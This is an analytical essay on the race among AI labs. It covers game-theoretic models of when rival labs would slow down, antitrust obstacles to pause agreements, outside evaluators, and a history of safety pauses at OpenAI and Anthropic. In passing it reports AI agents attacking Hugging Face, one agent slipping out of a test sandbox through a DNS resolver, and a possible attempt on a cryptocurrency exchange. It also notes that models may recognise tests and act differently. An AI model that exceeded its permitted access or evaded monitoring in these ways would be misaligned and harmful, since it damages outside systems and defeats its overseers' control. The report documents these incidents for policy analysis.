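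The measures that labs have proposed would use up little of the lead over China. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants written into law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Putting off a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Competition with China casts doubt on a slowdown of several years by one country, but it is a poor reason to reject any of these steps.

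The Astral Codex Ten essay makes a similar point about safety rules, which it estimates would cost American labs perhaps 1% or 2%, tiny compared with a tenfold advantage. It adds that most people who want to pause AI want China to pause as well. This answers the complaint about ordinary regulation, but the estimate doesn't cover a year's delay.

Others would use export controls to lengthen the American lead over China. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up. He called for much firmer action than the Biden administration had taken (Chhabra, 2025). Labs could use the extra time to work on safety, but export controls don't stop them from using it to speed up development instead.

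In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a small lead matters so much. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also count. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the country that built it would still control it.

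The objection that slowing down would endanger the United States' lead in AI is weaker than it sounds when applied to a single lab. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the national lead would barely change because OpenAI and Google would keep going, and Anthropic would lose customers mostly to American rivals. A common rule for American labs would remove that domestic threat but leave the foreign one. The threat from domestic rivals is therefore an argument against slowing down alone, while the threat from foreign rivals is a separate argument against a common rule, and it concerns the country's interests.

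### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue, mainly about countries, that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They describe the usual case for racing as the claim that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others. They model this case as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

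They then lower two of these numbers. Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because haste makes catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. Building faster also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

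The two philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Their numbers support this only in a narrow sense, because racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. If the opponent holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if the opponent races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The philosophers ask readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, and a slightly lower value for racing while the opponent holds back would turn the game into a stag hunt.

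Their case rests mainly on their other argument, that a country's choice changes what its opponent does. Suppose the opponent has a 20% chance of holding back if the country races. With the revised payoffs, restraint is the better choice if it raises that chance to at least 47%. They think such influence is realistic. Writing in 2025, they saw little sign that China was racing towards AGI, and warned that if the United States raced, it could prompt China to do the same. They do not say what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race either way.

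A similar argument applies to companies, for whom the value of arriving first may be even more doubtful. No lab has kept a large technical lead for long, and Google recovered after arriving late with a chatbot. In Gan's model, if a head start mattered half as much as he assumes, the same three labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8% without any agreement. They would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Executives who overestimate the gain from arriving first are therefore racing harder than their own interests justify.

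## When can rival labs hold back together?

Real labs can watch each other and change speed, but in most models of an AI race each lab chooses its speed only once. The risk that a rival will speed up in response can keep a lab from speeding up itself. In September 2026 Fudenberg and Koh asked when this risk would be enough to make two firms that care only about profit slow to a safe pace, with no government involved.

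### A safety threshold that keeps rising

Each firm in the model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its top speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, roughly the highest capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only after at least one firm passes the threshold, and the hazard rises or stays level as the gap between capability and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

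At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by *a* per year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit by *b* per year. In the model, *a* is larger than *b*. If the firms race together, each firm's profit grows by *a* − *b* per year. If they pace together, moving at speed *g* along the threshold, each firm's profit grows by only *g*(*a* − *b*) per year, but they face no danger.

A profit stream that grows at a steady rate is worth its current level divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant chance of disaster works like an addition to the discount rate. With r as the discount rate and λ as the hazard, each dollar of current yearly profit is therefore worth

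- 1 / (r − g(a − b)) if both firms pace
- 1 / (r − (a − b) + λ) if both firms race

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. In a real race the hazard would change as the gap widened, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a racing firm the same expected payoff.

Suppose the threshold rises at half of top speed (g = 0.5) and joint progress at full speed raises profits by 20% a year (a − b = 0.2). Pacing then halves the firms' profit growth from 20% to 10%, so pacing is at least as profitable as racing if racing would carry an effective hazard of at least 10% a year. At a discount rate of 25%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit. Racing is worth 10 years of current profit if the hazard is 5%, 6.7 years if it is 10%, and 5 years if it is 15%.

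A 10% chance of catastrophe over the 18 months that Gan simulated would be a hazard of about 7% a year, so on these numbers the firms would earn more by racing. Gan assumed a 75% chance, or about 92% a year, which is far above the threshold at which pacing becomes more profitable. But 20% growth is modest for this industry. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 77% in the year to September. If profits grew that fast and better models caused all of the growth, the firms would earn more by pacing only if the hazard reached about 29% a year. That threshold is probably too high, because the model assumes that growth continues forever, and no company can grow by 77% a year for long.

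### Racing, pacing or either

That calculation compares two things the firms might do together, but it doesn't show whether either firm would stick to its part. A pattern of behaviour lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for this. They depend on a and b separately, so let a be 0.5 and b be 0.3, which keeps the difference at 0.2.

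The lower cutoff, which determines whether a firm would cheat on a rival that is pacing, is (1 − g)(a − b), or 10%. This is the same number as before because the rival notices the cheating at once and starts racing too. The cheating firm then ends up in a joint race, so it gains by cheating only if a joint race is worth more than joint pacing.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)a, or 25%, and applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm slows down alone, it gives up 25 percentage points of growth instead of 10, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its business. Above 25%, a firm in the lead still gains by slowing for a while, because the added safety is worth more than the lost growth.

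| Effective hazard of racing | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing | Either firm would gain by breaking a joint slowdown |
| 10% to 25% | Racing or pacing | Each firm does best to match what it expects from the other |
| Above 25% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing even if its rival does not |

The width of the middle band is (1 − g)b, or 15 points. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, b would be zero and the band would disappear. Each firm would then slow down exactly when slowing together would benefit them both, and they would need no agreement. The labs therefore struggle to cooperate because they take business from each other.

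In the middle band, a firm that slows alone may lose very little. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then starts racing again, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, partly because the danger there is close to the upper cutoff. A firm that counts only profit would still race to avoid that loss.

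Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%, because the firms would give up less growth by staying behind it. Patience also helps when the hazard climbs during a race, since a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later years. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however quickly safety improves, because faster safety research also makes a race less dangerous.

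Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Those already far above the threshold race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to their existing models for too long. If the labs of 2026 have gone well beyond what they can control, this result suggests that they will race on too.

The model has only two firms, and safety improves at the same speed no matter how much they spend on it. With several labs, one that refused to slow down could still push the frontier past the threshold. The labs that slowed down would then have given up growth and would still face the hazard.

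### Promises that depend on a rival

A lab's stated intentions matter most when the hazard is in the middle band. At a hazard of 5%, a firm would break a promise to slow down, and at 30%, a leader would slow down without having promised to.

In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading labs verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Under these conditions, one serious foreign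 lab could prevent the pause from starting.

OpenAI made a bolder promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter does not define such a project or how close to that goal it must be, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, so the promise is too vague for a rival to plan around.

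By June 2026 OpenAI was arguing in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single lab. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework covered federal override in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else would depend. Without those, nobody could tell when the conditions of a promise had been met.

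*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, contains a simple test of whether a lab should trust such a promise. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the lab should hold back too when

p × (both hold back) + (1 − p) × (only this lab holds back)

is greater than

p × (only this lab races) + (1 − p) × (both race)

where each bracket stands for this lab's payoff. Each of the paper's five conditions for cooperation changes one term. The two-lab example with a 20% risk of catastrophe shows how much they matter. There, a lab needed to be about 44% sure of its rival before holding back. The table changes one payoff at a time by 4 points:

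| Condition | Change in the example | Trust the lab then needs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None; trust is p itself | 44% |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint pays 4 more | 36% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs 4 less | 29% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a cautious rival pays 4 less | 36% |
| Shared downside | A joint race costs 4 more | 29% |

When a lab doubts that its rival will hold back, it gives more weight to what happens if the rival races. Reducing what a lab loses by holding back alone therefore helps more than increasing what it gains if both hold back. This favours short steps that a lab can quickly reverse. If each lab slowed for two weeks and then checked on the others, none would risk much, and each would learn something about its rivals before the next step.

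The two papers differ on how to treat a lab that breaks an agreement. One of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies for sustaining pacing is a "grim trigger", in which both firms race for ever after any departure from the agreed speed. The threat is powerful, but it would be a poor rule for real labs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement, and that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from ending all cooperation. For example, a sudden jump in a rival's test scores could come from breaking the agreement or from a good research idea.

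### The value of a hidden lead

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible, to measure how much secrecy weakens restraint. A firm that secretly raced for a year would gain a lead of half a year's full-speed progress over a rival pacing at half speed (g = 0.5). By the time the rival responded, it could no longer close the gap.

Their formula gives the longest delay at which neither firm would cheat. These results use the same invented values as before, with a discount rate of 25% and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold:

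| Effective hazard of racing | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 11% | 5 months |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 2 years and 4 months |
| 25% or more | Any length |

The delays are long because profits in the example respond slowly to capability. If the growth effects, the discount rate and the hazard were all five times as large, each delay would be a fifth as long, so 11 months would become about nine weeks.

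Delaying releases, a popular form of caution, makes it harder for rival labs to hold back together. When Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models at the end of November, its rivals lost their easiest way of judging its progress. From outside, a lab that withholds a model for safety looks the same as one that is building a secret lead. A lab that delays its releases therefore needs to let outsiders see more of its research, or it may alarm the competitors it hopes to reassure.

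The formula probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes a hidden model can do no harm before its release. But OpenAI's unreleased prototype helped break into Hugging Face, and a lab that races in secret may suffer its own disaster before it gains anything from its lead.

### What outsiders can check

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-like access to the company in October and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

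Access during development matters because testing only the finished model misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks come from models the company uses internally, and many depend on its procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every system. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo does such work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the breach supports it.

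On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Mowshowitz was more pleased that OpenAI later published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time. Such data would help a rival more than a safety report would, because it relates directly to the rate of progress.

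Embedded evaluators are only one of three main ways to catch a lab that breaks an agreement on pace. The others are monitoring its computing power and requiring it to report incidents:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal test scores, planned training runs, which models researchers use, whether staff follow safety rules | Work that the lab hides from them; abilities that nobody has tested for |
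| Monitoring of computing power | How many chips a lab runs, and whether a very large training run is under way | Better algorithms; what a given chip is doing, unless inspectors can see the workload |
| Incident reports | That safeguards failed, and how the lab responded | Fast progress that causes no accident; failures that staff overlook or conceal |

Evaluators are best placed to check a rule like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period because they can look up which model the lab's researchers used on a given day, which a count of chips would not reveal.

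One advantage of monitoring computing power is that large data centres are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training, so that inspectors could compare them with the lab's account of the run. But much of training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of that computation looks like ordinary customer use. Better algorithms can also raise capability without more chips.

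Rivals learn the least about each other's speed from incident reports. A company can't report a problem that its staff have overlooked, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach, so a lab that files no reports may be careful or may not be looking for problems. But the reports do help labs estimate the hazard, and that estimate determines whether cooperation is worthwhile.

Limits on what evaluators may tell the public make all of this harder. Anthropic keeps its computing and training data private because they are commercially sensitive, but rivals would most want to check those figures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way around this, although Apollo designed it for safety rather than the pace of development. The developer makes specific claims, and the evaluator publicly confirms or rejects them. For instance, a lab could claim that it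 had used no more than 20% of its compute for capability research that month. Rivals would learn whether this was true without seeing the lab's compute records.

The labs would still have to believe the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges shares Karpf's concern that Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, and adds that METR has too few staff. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI lab employees, and has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They matter less if its job is to tell OpenAI whether Anthropic has kept a promise, because OpenAI can judge METR for itself and could insist on adding an evaluator it chose. Amodei's June proposals would also require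 every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would make it harder for a lab to end the checks when they became inconvenient.

### When an agreement on pace becomes illegal

Even if the labs could verify a joint slowdown, American law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output. A promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like such an agreement.

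Felstead shows how much depends on the design of the agreement, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, labs test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
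| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to test, notify each other and pause | High; a court might condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain; the labs would have a better case for the rule of reason |
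| Legal requirement | A law orders labs to pause | None for labs that obey it |

Features such as firm commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but Felstead points out that they are also evidence of an illegal agreement. METR is already part of the way to being a mutual auditor through its position inside Anthropic and its agreement with OpenAI. The legal danger would come from a promise by either company to stop when the other's model fails a test, and neither has made one.

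Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to defend themselves by pointing to safety. In 1978 an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, where the danger could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation first.

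The first case came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four paying subscribers had sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the other leaders' public replies that day, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

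Their case looks weak on the public record. None of the leaders who replied named a speed or a date, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself amount to an agreement. But the potential cost is large enough to worry a careful company, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a slowdown made 100 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the award $3.6 billion, more than twice the estimated cost to one lab of a six-week delay.

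Publicly promising to slow down if rivals do can expose a lab to accusations of inviting collusion. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis had used a call with investors to explain the terms on which it would stop competing so hard on price. Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others did has a similar structure, but the comparison is limited because the statement concerns safety instead of prices and Anthropic made it while calling for a public process.

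Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. Labs can warn each other about incidents and share methods for aligning models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A federal law gives standards bodies some protection by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason, which weighs an activity's effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The risk grows when competitors discuss prices, release dates or how much computing power each will devote to its next model. A detailed agreement on pace would be hard to reach without discussing release dates and computing power.

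Companies can also legally lobby together for a law that limits competition. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned against trucking firms. So the labs can jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, even though it would be legally risky to agree on such a limit among themselves.

### An exemption, guidance or a law

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both can be right, because existing law lets labs admit evaluators and share test methods, while a joint limit on speed is much harder to defend. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's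 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The case for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can stop useful cooperation before any court has ruled on it. A lab's lawyers may advise against a pause that a judge would eventually have approved, and the race continues in the meantime. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

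Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and permission to agree on limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

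A stronger reason for caution applies even to sincere companies. Cartels often collapse because members secretly sell more than they agreed to. Evaluators who can prove that every lab has kept to a slower pace would solve that problem whether the labs agreed to slow down for safety or to save on research and keep prices high. An exemption would therefore need a public body to decide when the danger justified the limit, and to end it afterwards.

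The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and found that most rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw their guidance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

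The government has several ways to authorise cooperation:

- **General guidance.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. These could explain when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason.
- **An answer to a specific proposal.** The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC can give an advisory opinion.
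- **A supervised agreement.** The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Medical suppliers worked under one during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the act exists mainly to secure supplies, so a plan to produce less would be an awkward fit.
- **A binding rule.** Congress could order labs to stop when a model passes a set level of capability. A company that obeys such an order is not conspiring with anyone.

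Guidance and letters are quick, and they are probably enough for shared testing and incident reports. But they do not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue, so a cautious lab would want protection written into law for an explicit limit on speed.

A binding rule would also work in cases where an exemption would not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, permission to cooperate is most useful in the middle band, where firms would slow down if they trusted each other. Below the lower cutoff, they would cheat on any voluntary agreement, even a lawful one. A law could slow them down there too, but it would reduce their profits, so they would have no self-interested reason to ask for it, even if the public wanted it.

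## What have labs done when caution had a price?

No law or joint agreement yet limits how fast an American lab may develop AI, so every slowdown so far has been one company's decision. The first involved a model that is weak by today's standards.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so it gave up little money, but it lost some goodwill among researchers, who complained of hype and could not check its results.

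OpenAI let a few university groups test the model in the meantime. Readers in a Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave articles from the version OpenAI had released in August. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so OpenAI had gained about six months. In 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so the delay slowed the spread of one model but had no visible effect on research.

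### Promises in writing

Google and Anthropic were holding back chatbots in 2022 when ChatGPT overtook them. Labs then began to write down in advance what would make them stop. In its first safety framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise applied whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe.

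The first serious test of the framework came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. Anthropic released it without pausing and applied stricter safeguards the same day, before it was sure the model needed them. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against theft by employees who already had access to the systems holding the model. Anthropic had written that standard itself and also judged whether it had met it.

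The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind has also said that its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones. If several labs keep such clauses, one company's reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

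In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the revised framework's reason, that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay a dangerous model if the company had a significant lead.

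| Written rule | When the lab must slow or stop | What changes if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level of danger before OpenAI has safeguards for that level | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model is dangerous and Anthropic is well ahead | Anthropic may carry on if the rival is close behind |

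Anthropic's reason for the change is somewhat persuasive, since a careful lab that stops for a year may lose the lead to a careless one. But the argument is weaker for short pauses, because few rivals could turn a three-week delay into a lasting lead. Every lab's leaders can also believe that theirs is the careful one. And the narrower promise may rarely apply, because Anthropic's lead on Epoch AI's index in November lasted about a week.

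### Mythos Preview and its selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not put it on general sale. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The company released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that even this release was "deliberately more conservative".

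Anthropic kept Mythos, its strongest model, off the open market for about two months. It offered the selected users up to $100 million in free use, less than 1% of the revenue it expected that quarter. It also gave up whatever other customers would have paid, but that may not have been much. Demand for Anthropic's computing power exceeded supply, so it could use the chips to run other models that customers were already waiting for. Withholding a model costs a lab less when it is short of chips than when it has chips sitting idle.

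The partners could judge how well the model found flaws, which gave outsiders a better check than they had at first on GPT-2. But the partners could not see how Anthropic's own researchers were using it. OpenAI also restricted a cyber model to vetted defenders that spring, but both companies kept selling their general-purpose models.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

OpenAI's pauses went further because they interrupted research. On 20 July, staff discovered that the company's agents were attacking Hugging Face and shut the agents down. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work one task at a time.

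OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. The company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Any work on Astra that did not meet the new security standard had to wait, and OpenAI moved safety research into the secure systems first. This is the clearest case of a lab's promise about when to stop leading to a delay in a model. However, OpenAI tested the model itself and could have reached a conclusion that required no delay.

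OpenAI also introduced a much shorter kind of pause. Automated monitors now watch what models do during training and testing, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run. A false alarm wastes a few hours of computing at most, far less than a two-week halt after an accident, so even a company with no interest in slowing down would want the monitors to work.

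On 20 September, an OpenAI agent found another way out while taking a test of information search, although it had no permission to go online. It had access to a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that OpenAI's August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and an OpenAI safety lead wrote that "all inference" for the most capable ones had stopped, which meant that nobody was running them.

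OpenAI resumed frontier training on 23 October, with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The second pause lasted about four weeks from the announcement. It was broader than the first because OpenAI's researchers could not use their best models to speed up their own work. In that respect it resembled the waiting period Anthropic adopted in November, but it was twice as long, happened only once, and was forced on OpenAI by an accident.

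The two pauses lasted about six weeks in total. Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down can hurt them competitively, but OpenAI's position hardly seems to have suffered. Its GPT-6.2 Astra drew roughly level with Anthropic's best model in November, even though no other leading lab is known to have paused alongside OpenAI. Some of Astra's training may have taken place before the pauses, so some of their effect could still appear in a later model.

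Outsiders had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account. It signed its agreements with METR and three other assessors only in November, after both pauses had ended. Transluce AI, an independent research firm, did find evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote, and he thought its report might not cover everything that had happened that weekend. If a pause depends on a company reporting its own failures, incomplete reporting could prevent it from starting.

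In August Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). That commitment went further than the company's written clause about rivals, but it was easier to make while OpenAI had little choice. If the company had resumed training before fixing its test environments, it would have risked another attack on somebody else's computers while state attorneys general were already investigating the first.

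### Putting off the stock offering

OpenAI also gave its safety work as the reason for postponing its stock offering to 2027. This may well be true, since a listing takes up a lot of executives' time and shareholders who expect steady growth could make later pauses harder. But OpenAI also has other reasons to wait, because it faces subpoenas and a lawsuit that it would have to describe to investors.

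Postponing its listing did not hold back any of OpenAI's models. It also did not leave the company short of money, since OpenAI raised $11 billion privately by November. If investors pay more for its shares in 2027 than they would have in 2026, OpenAI will gain from the wait. Anthropic instead went ahead with its listing on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called it the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after listing.

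### November's releases

Both companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 alongside a new version of Mythos, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch AI's index was above the trend of the previous two years. Two months after the leaders of both companies had agreed that the industry must slow down, the capabilities of publicly available models were rising faster than before. The companies had made most of the decisions behind those models well before September, so we can't yet tell from the index whether the leaders meant what they said.

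Staff were more worried about the unreleased models. On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

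Delaying a release would cost a lab sales without slowing its research. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI has said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Each had found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that one lab's silence could have protected the public only until the other found them too.

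### Anthropic's six weeks

Unlike OpenAI's delay, Anthropic's was not forced by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Dario Amodei's essay that explains the decision. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The passage describes a delay to training, which will postpone a release only later, though some headline writers called it a pause in releases.

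Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

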